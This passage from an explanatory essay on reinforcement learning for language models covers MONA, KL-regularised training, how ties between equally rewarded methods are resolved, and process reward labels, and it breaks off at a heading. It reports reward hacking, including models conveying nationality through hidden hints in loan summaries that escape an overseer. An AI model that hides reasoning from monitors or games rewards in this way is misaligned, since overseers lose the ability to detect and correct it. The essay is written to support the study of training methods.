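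The short horizon therefore doesn't help distinguish two methods that earn the same reward at every step. MONA can't separate a careless solver from a careful one if their lines receive the same scores, or two models that write the same lines by different hidden computations. The short horizon matters when overseers prefer one plan but later rewards could outweigh their preference. Suppose that two plans both earn 1 at the end, and the overseer's forecast for the first step is 0.8 for a plan they understand and 0.2 for one they don't. If ordinary training adds the forecast to the reward, the totals are 1.8 and 1.2, and it favours the plan they understand. If the other plan later earns an extra 0.7, its total rises to 1.9, and ordinary training favours it instead. MONA uses only the 0.8 and 0.2, so it favours the plan they understand in both cases.

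### What a short horizon can't prevent

MONA has no effect on bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. For example, a chatbot can earn reward by flattering its user in one response. In the coding experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised each of the ten test inputs and returned a stored answer, which would have required no planning at the earlier step.

Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that they can judge each one accurately and that the system can't do unacceptable harm within one. For a weak system, the steps could be long. Farquhar and colleagues say the limit might be severe for a system far more capable than people, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

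### The cost in performance

A short horizon also prevents training from discovering good plans that overseers don't understand. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer asked to forecast its usefulness would have given it a low score, so Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Byrnes uses the same example.

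Byrnes expects this kind of training to lose much more than exceptional moves. He asks readers to imagine working on a project while believing, every time they write an email, that the world will end as they press Send. They would care only about how sensible the email looks to their boss, who will judge it without sending it. Even a lazy employee expects the recipient to reply and the boss to hold another meeting next week. A system trained on single steps has no reason to care about the reply, except to the extent that the boss considers it. The boss also lacks the knowledge the system has built up during the project. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the boss had done it alone, unless each audit repeated much of the work.

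Farquhar and colleagues have a mathematical argument that the cost need not be large. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that an expert policy $\pi$ would be expected to earn from situation $s$ onwards, and suppose the overseer uses this value as the forecast. For each action $a$, MONA then compares

$$r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. This is the reward for taking action $a$ once and letting the expert do the rest. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so MONA's choice is at least as good by this measure. By a standard result, a policy that chooses this way at every step earns at least as much overall as the expert. If the expert is already the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good one.

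The proof shows that looking only one step ahead doesn't worsen performance if overseers can forecast exactly how well the expert would do from every situation. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who doubts that overseers could make good forecasts about a project they haven't followed.

Because forecasting happens during training, overseers could spend far longer on each forecast than the system would have when it acts. They could also commission a research team or set up a prediction market. But better forecasters can create new problems. In the loan experiment, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the summary's approval. The overseer would then reward the trick without learning that it existed.

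Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They also warned developers who already use a monitor's verdict as a training reward against training over the full horizon, unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning like that in the loan summaries.

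## What selects one method among several that score the same

In the coding experiment with MONA, varied tests and repeated tests earned the same reward, and the model kept writing fairly varied ones. According to Premise 3, when methods earn the same reward like this, inductive bias and reachability determine which one training produces, regardless of what the designers intended. We can calculate part of this exactly, but the answer depends on the rule used to update the policy.

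### When a tie keeps its old proportions

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the movement by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For one problem, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving response $y$, $R(y)$ the reward and $\beta > 0$ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

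$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The best policy turns out to be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

To prove it, take logarithms, which gives $R(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of $R(y)$ in the first formula, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

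Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use this identity, which comes from earlier work. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. For two methods $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(R(a) - R(b))/\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the methods keep their old ratio.

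Suppose a model solves a problem by the intended method 6% of the time and by a shortcut 2% of the time, and fails the other 92%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Intended method | Shortcut | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 29.3% | 9.8% | 60.9% |
| Optimum with β = 0.2 | 69.6% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Keeping only the successes | 75% | 25% | 0% |

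The last row is the limit as the penalty approaches zero, which developers could also reach by discarding every failure and training the model to reproduce the rest. The intended method stays three times as likely as the shortcut in every row. The model's accuracy rises from 8% to 100%, but a quarter of its correct answers still come from the shortcut.

Unchanged proportions would also explain why outcome training barely changed the share of right answers with flawed working in Uesato and colleagues' imitation model and in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Both results are averages over many problems, however, so opposite shifts on different problems could have cancelled out.

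The same formula shows that a small reward can break a tie. If approved working earns a bonus of 0.1 and β is 0.05, the ratio is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a ratio of three to one becomes about 22 to one.

### When the likelier method pulls ahead

The other calculation follows training step by step. Suppose the model stores a number $z_i$, called a logit, for each response, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

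$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The plain policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward, $J = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$. Increasing $z_i$ makes response $i$ more likely and every other response less likely:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_k}{\partial z_i} = \pi_k \left(\mathbf{1}[k = i] - \pi_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k = i]$ is 1 if $k$ and $i$ are the same response and 0 if they aren't. Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives

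$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i \sum_k \pi_k r_k = \pi_i (r_i - J)$$

In the example, $J$ starts at 0.08. The first update moves the logit of the intended method by 0.06 × 0.92 = 0.055 and that of the shortcut by 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.018, both multiplied by the learning rate. The methods earn the same reward, but the model uses the intended one three times as often, so training pushes it up three times as hard. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so for two methods that both earn 1,

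$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(1 - J)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $a$ is the likelier method and the model still fails sometimes. If we treat failure as a single response and make the steps very small, the example develops like this:

| Share of answers that are right | Intended method | Shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (start) | 6% | 2% | 3 to 1 |
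| 50% | 44.1% | 5.9% | 7.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 85.8% | 4.2% | 20 to 1 |
| 99% | 97.5% | 1.5% | 65 to 1 |

The shortcut becomes more common at first and then less common, although it earns full reward throughout. With unlimited training, the ratio of the intended method to the shortcut would grow without limit. This helps the designers only because the intended method started ahead. If the shortcut had started at 6% and the intended method at 2%, the model would have ended up taking the shortcut 97.5% of the time.

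Byrnes uses "finders keepers" to describe a related effect in systems that learn from errors in predicting reward. Once such a system has found something that predicts reward well, it has little error left to learn from. The factor $(1 - J)$ has a similar effect. When a model is right 99% of the time, even a perfect method that it finds late gets very little reinforcement. This does not apply to the KL-regularised optimum, which depends on the starting probabilities and not on the order in which the model finds methods.

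So the ratio stays fixed at the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, and also when developers retrain on successes and the model reproduces them exactly. It also stays fixed under an update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta(r - J)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities, provided the averages are exact. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses GRPO using an update of this form for single tokens, the small pieces of text a language model writes one at a time. But the ratio widens under small gradient steps on separate logits.

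A real language model matches none of these descriptions. Its responses share weights, so reinforcing one method can also strengthen or weaken another, and it learns from limited samples instead of exact averages. We can use the calculations to decide what to look for, but we need experiments to find out which of them comes closer to how a real model behaves.

### The bias towards nearby solutions

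Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach the ones closest to the starting model in KL divergence. To study why models forget old skills when they learn new ones, they used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. They rewarded only success and added no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, these models kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained to imitate written answers or recorded demonstrations.

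Their cleanest experiment is designed so that several answers earn the same reward. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, which counts as correct if both digits are odd or both are even. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all earn full reward, so the network can divide its answers among these five in any proportions and still get a perfect score.

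The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost when trained by reward and when trained on several sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. A third followed the distribution closest to the starting network's among those that are always correct. That distribution drops the wrong digits and scales up the probabilities of the correct ones, just as keeping only the successes gave 75% and 25% above.

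Training by reward caused less forgetting than training on either arbitrary set of labels, and training on the closest labels caused the least. The KL divergence between the starting network and the trained one accounted for about 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

This is good evidence that reward training ends nearer the starting policy than an arbitrary perfect solution would. But it can't have ended at the nearest perfect solution, because then the closest labels would have had no advantage. We would expect such a gap if gradient steps widen the ratios between tied answers, though the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause.

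Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy gradients converge to the closest solution, but it covers a different update from the one in the table above, where the ratio grew from 3 to 65. In the proof, each update reweights the current policy towards its successes, then fits a new policy to the result. The fit must be exact every time, or its errors must add up to a finite total. Small softmax steps don't satisfy this. In the example, the failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The researchers also warn that neural networks may not meet another of the proof's assumptions, about the shape of the set of available policies.

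Several papers from 2026 test how far the rule extends. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that an explicit KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They attribute most of the reduction in forgetting to training on the current model's own attempts.

That can't be the whole explanation, because self-distillation also trains on the model's own attempts and behaves differently. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct solution and acts as a teacher, giving feedback on every token of the attempts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that this can widen the gap between two equally correct answers, even at the optimum. The solution given to the teacher is usually of the common kind, and the teacher favours attempts that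 resemble it. In a toy task with two separate regions of equally rewarded actions, self-distillation collapsed into one region at every strength of KL penalty, whereas GRPO kept both whenever the penalty was above zero.

They then trained a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs of named things, where some routes ran through birds, for example, and others through fruit. Any route to the target counted as correct. The model used the fewest kinds of route after self-distillation. It also used relatively few after GRPO, and adding a reward for variety increased the number. The routes did not all succeed equally often, because longer ones were harder to complete, so differences in success could explain part of the narrowing under GRPO.

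In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that the target of self-distillation is generally further from the starting model than it needs to be to achieve its success rate. They also trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. At the end, the models trained with GRPO scored higher than the starting model in every category tested. One version of self-distillation at first scored 56% on competition mathematics, far better than GRPO, but had fallen to 34% by the end.

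Self-distillation gives feedback on every token, which is much more detailed than a reward for the answer. Among methods that reach the same result, it favours those that resemble a solution that happened to succeed. Detailed feedback favours the intended method only if something in it reflects what the designers want.

### Methods that training never samples

Both calculations assume that the model sometimes uses each method. If a method has probability $p$ in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent attempts is

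$$1 - (1 - p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

A training run with 10,000 problems and 64 attempts at each has 640,000 attempts in total. A method with a one-in-a-million probability per attempt has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once. For a method with a probability of one in a hundred million, the chance is about 0.6%. Even if both methods would earn the same reward, training would almost certainly never encounter the rarer one.

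On a single problem, chance affects much more common methods. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 traces per problem, and a shortcut with a 2% probability would be missing from all of them about 14% of the time. The three-to-one ratio in the earlier example therefore holds only on average.

Designers avoid bizarre strategies that the model is unlikely to reach, but they also miss brilliant ones. Rewarding individual steps doesn't remove this limit, because judges can't approve a step that the model never writes. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* says that reinforcement on final answers typically strengthens reasoning paths that the model already has, as do outcome and process reward models.

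But a calculation from the starting model can badly underestimate how likely a long training run is to produce a method, because training changes the probabilities. Suppose a method needs three moves, each with a probability of 1%, so that the probability of all three is one in a million. If easier problems reward each move separately and training raises each probability to 50%, the probability of all three rises to one in eight.

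*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports an experiment in an artificial world of symbol-rewriting rules. A model rewarded only for its final answers learned to combine simpler skills to solve problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Retraining on successful attempts helped early but then levelled off. So a strategy that looks unreachable at the start of training, whether good or bad, may become reachable later.

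### Competition between formats

It is easier to see what training selects if we know what the model learned beforehand. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included up to three collections of worked mathematics solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two used different styles of program and the third used ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school problems and counted how often each format appeared.

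The models quickly settled on one format. In one experiment, a 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one program style and 28% in the other, but ended up using the rarer style almost exclusively. The rarer style was also more accurate, so the two did not score the same. The researchers then doubled the amount of the more common style in the original data. The starting proportions were similar and the rarer style was still more accurate, but the model settled on the more common style and finished with lower accuracy.

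A model with a billion parameters moved towards prose, although prose was initially its least common format and not its most accurate. Neither of the two calculations predicts this, because each would favour a format that was more common or earned more reward. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, part of the inductive bias was in how fast each format could improve, which counting the starting model's solutions wouldn't reveal.

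One small observation comes closer to a true tie. A model trained on only one program style at first used two kinds of quotation mark around the note at the top of its programs, then settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The choice of mark doesn't affect whether a program gives the right answer, so the reward did not directly favor either. Because the original ratio did not persist, the result looks more like the softmax calculation, unless one kind of mark happened to accompany better programs.

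The training algorithm also mattered. PPO and its newer relative GRPO both led to a single dominant format. Retraining the original model on its own successes shifted the formats only mildly, as we'd expect if this update roughly keeps the old proportions. Zhao and colleagues think the shift was probably small because they restarted from the original model in each round. A stronger KL penalty during PPO also preserved some solutions in a rival format, with similar final accuracy.

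### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers can give all methods the same expected reward by randomly assigning each response a reward of 1 or 0, with even odds whatever the response contains. Based on expected reward alone, we would predict no change in the model's preferences on average, so if some behaviour reliably becomes more common, the cause must be something other than a difference in reward.

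In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with different kinds of reward. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model's method also changed. Before training, it wrote program code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of solutions. After training with uninformative rewards, it did so in more than 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same training.

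One proposed explanation for the change is clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a rise of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't go above 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour. On this account, the algorithm strengthens habits from the starting model even when the reward doesn't favour them.

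Other researchers dispute both the explanation and the gains. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that clipping makes a model's output more predictable but supplies no useful learning signal. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. In their account, an accurate model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and testing. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differ from official or standardised ones, so some of the apparent gain may depend on how researchers tested the original model.

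Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with uninformative rewards activates memory-based shortcuts. If that is right, training strengthened recall, a method most designers would reject, even though the reward did not favour it over reasoning.

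Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo 2, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't fully explain their results. They took one copy from the end of pretraining, which used mostly web data, and another from slightly later, after the developers had switched to higher-quality and task-focused data. Each copy wrote a set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to both sets. They then trained both copies on each set, 16 times per combination.

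| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The two copies learned different amounts from identical responses with identical rewards. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference, which must come from something in the starting model.

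The effect was usually smaller than the best runs suggest. The average gain was 4.5 points and the best result was 80%, which means that most runs gained little or nothing. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, but choosing the best run by its accuracy uses that information. The averages are therefore better evidence of what training tends to do.

A model's score doesn't show how it will respond to training, either. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo 2 that both solved 3.5% of the problems. When they trained both copies by rewarding correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. They use "reachability" to mean how far a given amount of training can improve a model, which is broader than the chance that the model samples a given method.

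The prompt also affected the outcome. In another experiment with random rewards, the researchers replaced every question with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they removed it. The instruction led the model to produce something that training could strengthen, even without a real problem or an informative reward.

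### Where the designers' intentions come in

This supports premise 3, but the phrase "not on what the designers meant" needs qualifying. The designers chose the starting model, its training data, the prompts and the update rule, and each of these can change which of the equally scoring methods the model learns. In the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, the designers' intentions can enter through the reward or the starting probabilities. When the rewards are equal, only the starting probabilities can favour the intended method, because the strength of the penalty affects both methods alike.

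Uesato and colleagues trained two different starting models on final answers, and the results fit this. The model with the lower final trace error had first imitated human-written solutions, which showed how their writers thought the problems should be solved. The reward didn't show this. The comparison is only suggestive, because raters disagreed so often that the other model's trace error could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, a range that includes the first model's 12.1%.

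Designers can also be wrong about which of their choices had an effect. In MONA's loan experiment, the model conveyed nationality mostly through hints, even in the run that accidentally rewarded open mentions. The model probably rarely mentioned nationality openly to begin with, so training had few mentions to reward or punish. Anyone who saw only the intended runs, which penalised open mentions, would conclude instead that the penalty had taught the model to avoid them. A single accidental run can't settle which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's behaviour is a response to the reward its designers had in mind.

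If real training resembles the softmax calculation, the timing of designers' changes also matters. Suppose the shortcut starts at 6% and the intended method at 2%. At the start, each update pushes the intended method up by 0.02 × 0.92, or about 0.018, times the learning rate. Once the model is right 99% of the time, the intended method has fallen to 1.5% and the push is 0.015 × 0.01, about 120 times weaker. A few good demonstrations before training could make the intended method more likely than the shortcut, and the same reward would then strengthen the intended one. After training, designers would need either enough demonstrations to overcome the shortcut's 65-to-one advantage or a reward that scores the two methods differently.

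## Whether a step reward says anything the outcome reward does not

Many of the step-level rewards that developers call process rewards can't distinguish between two equally successful methods. Some cancel out over a complete trace, so methods that earned the same total reward before still do. Others come from the outcome itself, because developers score a step by how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step.

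### Rewards that cancel over a whole trace

Researchers were rewarding intermediate progress long before anyone trained language models to reason, mainly to help agents that would otherwise wait a long time for their first reward, but this could go badly wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

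Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this, known as potential-based shaping. Give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might estimate how close the agent is to success. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, riding away from the goal costs exactly what riding towards it earned, so a full circle earns nothing.

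The same thing happens in written reasoning. Suppose a trace has three lines. It starts from the problem alone, $s_0$, and each line leads to a new situation, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The outcome reward $R$ arrives with the last line, $\gamma$ is 1, and a finished trace has a potential of 0. The total reward is

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [R + 0 - \Phi(s_2)] = R - \Phi(s_0)$$

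The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total is the outcome reward minus a number that depends only on the problem.

The table applies this to the face-mask problem, using invented chances of reaching the right answer as potentials. The chance is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 after the first line. The sentence about days lowers it to 0.8, and a sound second line raises it to 0.95 instead.

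| Trace | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence about days | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sound throughout | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The model loses 0.1 for the nonsensical sentence but gains more for the last line, because its chance of success had further to rise. The two traces therefore still have the same total reward, as they did under the outcome reward.

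Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this kind leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Klassen points out that it also preserves ties between mediocre policies, because the subtraction is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to keep the best policies best unless designers know more about the task. A step reward that breaks ties therefore lacks this guarantee.

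Shaping can still speed up learning, which might affect which of two tied methods training finds first. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for certain agents that learn by estimating future reward, shaping has the same effect on updates as changing the initial estimates. Shaping can therefore be part of the inductive bias for these agents. For the plain policy gradient, even this effect disappears if the averages are exact. Shaping lowers the reward still to come from situation $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ whichever line the model writes next, so it does not favor one line over another.

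The cancellation depends on training that counts every reward up to the end of the trace. With MONA's one-step horizon, the sound second line would earn 0.05 and the other −0.1, so the model would learn to write the sound one. But the sound line would earn more because it is more likely to lead to the right answer. If both lines left the same chance of success, they would earn the same reward under MONA too.

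### Scoring a step by what follows it

Developers have to estimate the chance of success before they can use it as a potential or directly as a step label. A common method, from a project called Math-Shepherd, needs no human labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used it in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They split solutions into steps and had a model finish the solution eight times from each step. A step's soft label is the share of those continuations that reached the known right answer, and its hard label is positive if at least one did.

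Suppose one step contains a mistake that the model usually recovers from, and another is correct but leaves a lot of difficult work.

| Step | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label | Human label of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but easy to recover from | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Correct but hard to continue | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct | Correct |

The soft labels score the wrong step much higher than the correct one, and the hard labels are the same for both. A person who checked whether each step is true would rank the correct one higher.

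More continuations wouldn't fix this, because the soft labels may accurately estimate something other than correctness. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. Labels from continuations train a value model. A step's label can also change with the model that continues from it, even though the step's correctness doesn't, because a stronger model will recover from more mistakes and finish more of the difficult work.

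Sampling only eight continuations makes the hard label noisy. If a correct step leads to the right answer 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and the step gets a negative hard label. A wrong step that leads to the right answer at the same rate has a 57% chance of a positive hard label.

Most mistakes make the right answer less likely, so continuation labels can show where a failed solution went wrong, which a single outcome label can't. But they only measure the outcome in more detail and add no other standard for judging a step. If "there are 2 days in a day" and a true sentence in its place are followed by the right answer equally often, the labels won't distinguish them, however many continuations are sampled.

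### How the labels compare in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from several sources, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They used ProcessBench to test whether each reward model could find the first error in a solution, and they also tested whether it could pick a solution with the right answer from eight attempts.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer picked from eight |
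|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, the researchers' own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same solutions with different labels. Labels from a model that reads the steps improved error-finding by 6.4 points over labels from continuations. Human labels did better still with less than a third as much data, but they covered different problems and solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. The models are small and date from early 2025, and the gaps between the rows are more informative than the scores.

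The model trained on the researchers' continuation labels scored higher than the model trained on human labels on grade-school problems (74.0 to 68.2), but lower on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (19.8 to 44.3). On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. We would expect this if continuations often fail after a correct step in a hard problem.

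The last column almost reverses the order. The researchers' continuation labels came first and the human labels third, but the gaps are small, and taking the most common answer did better than any of them, at 66.2%. A value model is well suited to this test because the test counts only final answers. A developer who chose step labels by this test could therefore discard the ones that best identify wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that the models had partly come to score outcomes.

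Zhang and colleagues then combined two sources of labels, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge model placed its first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But the filter probably removes examples that would teach the model to tell flawed solutions from sound ones when both reach the right answer. If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the judge should mark that step as wrong, while at least one of eight continuations will probably succeed. The two sources then disagree, and the filter removes the solution.

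### When simulated outcomes supply the approval

Continuations can also bring back the incentives that MONA removes. MONA rewards an action based on its immediate result and an overseer's forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues tested replacing the forecast with a simulation. In the loan experiment, they had a frozen model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval.

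Training still optimised only one step ahead, but the unwanted behaviour returned. The model again conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions depended on it. Summaries that hinted at nationality earned more approval because they led to better-rewarded decisions, although no overseer had looked at the hints and found them acceptable.

Farquhar and colleagues reject several automatic ways of producing step labels, including Math-Shepherd's, because approval that comes from outcomes favours whatever the outcome reward favours. Their experiment concerns a misspecified reward rather than a tie, but the cause is the same in both cases.

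### When outcomes teach as much as steps

In theory, step labels may matter less than people think. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that if the training data cover enough of what the learned policy might do, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

The proof is about learning from a fixed collection of traces. With process data, each step has its own reward. With outcome data, each trace has only the total, but a developer can search for the step rewards whose totals fit best and then train on those. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of policy $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the average under the fitted rewards. For $n$ traces of $H$ steps, with high probability,

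$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the symbol $\lesssim$ ignores constants. One of the candidates must be the true reward function. Four times as much data halves the bound.

The number $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any step in any situation more often than the policy that produced the data. Suppose $\pi$ always makes a particular choice at each of ten steps, the policy that produced the data makes that choice half the time, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. Then $C$ is 2, but the full sequence of ten choices appears in only one of every 1,024 traces on average, so it is surprising that coverage of single steps is enough.

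In written reasoning, however, a situation includes everything the model has written so far. To cover the last step, the data must then cover the whole trace, as the paper acknowledges for models that write one token at a time. $C$ can therefore become enormous, which weakens the guarantees for both outcome and process data.

None of this distinguishes between policies that earn the same reward, because the proof guarantees only a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward. If a careful solver and a careless one both earn the maximum, either would satisfy that guarantee.

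The proof also defines the outcome reward more broadly than a check of the final answer, as the sum of the true step rewards. If each sound line in a three-line solution is worth a third of a point, the face-mask trace totals 2/3 and a flawless solution totals 1. These totals differ only because they take the working into account, whereas a check of the final answer gives both traces 1. The simplest way to fit such a check into the proof is to put the whole reward on the last step, and then the process data add no information to the outcome data.

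A second result in the paper is about step rewards that come from continuations. Let $Q^\mu(s,a)$ be the average total reward if the model takes step $a$ in situation $s$ and some policy $\mu$ finishes the task, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be the average if $\mu$ takes over at $s$. The difference is the advantage of the step:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

The advantage function of any policy $\mu$ can serve as an optimal step reward, because when it replaces the original reward, the total for every policy $\pi$ is

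$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The last term is the same for every $\pi$, so it does not change which policies are best or which are tied. In written reasoning, where the next situation is the old text plus the new line, this is potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential.

Developers who add up the raw values $Q^\mu$ instead can end up with a worse policy. In the paper's example, an agent first chooses room b or room c, then makes a second choice. In b it can earn 1 or 0, and in c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ picks the lower reward in both rooms, so entering b scores 0 and entering c scores 1/2. The best route through b then totals 0 + 1 = 1, and the best route through c totals 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. Training on these scores sends the agent to c, where it earns 2/3 instead of the 1 it could have earned in b.

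Raw continuation scores can also break ties, but not in a way that helps designers. If every line scores 0.9, a sound three-line solution totals 2.7 and an equally sound six-line solution totals 5.4, so the model learns to write more lines.

### Breaking a tie without losing accuracy

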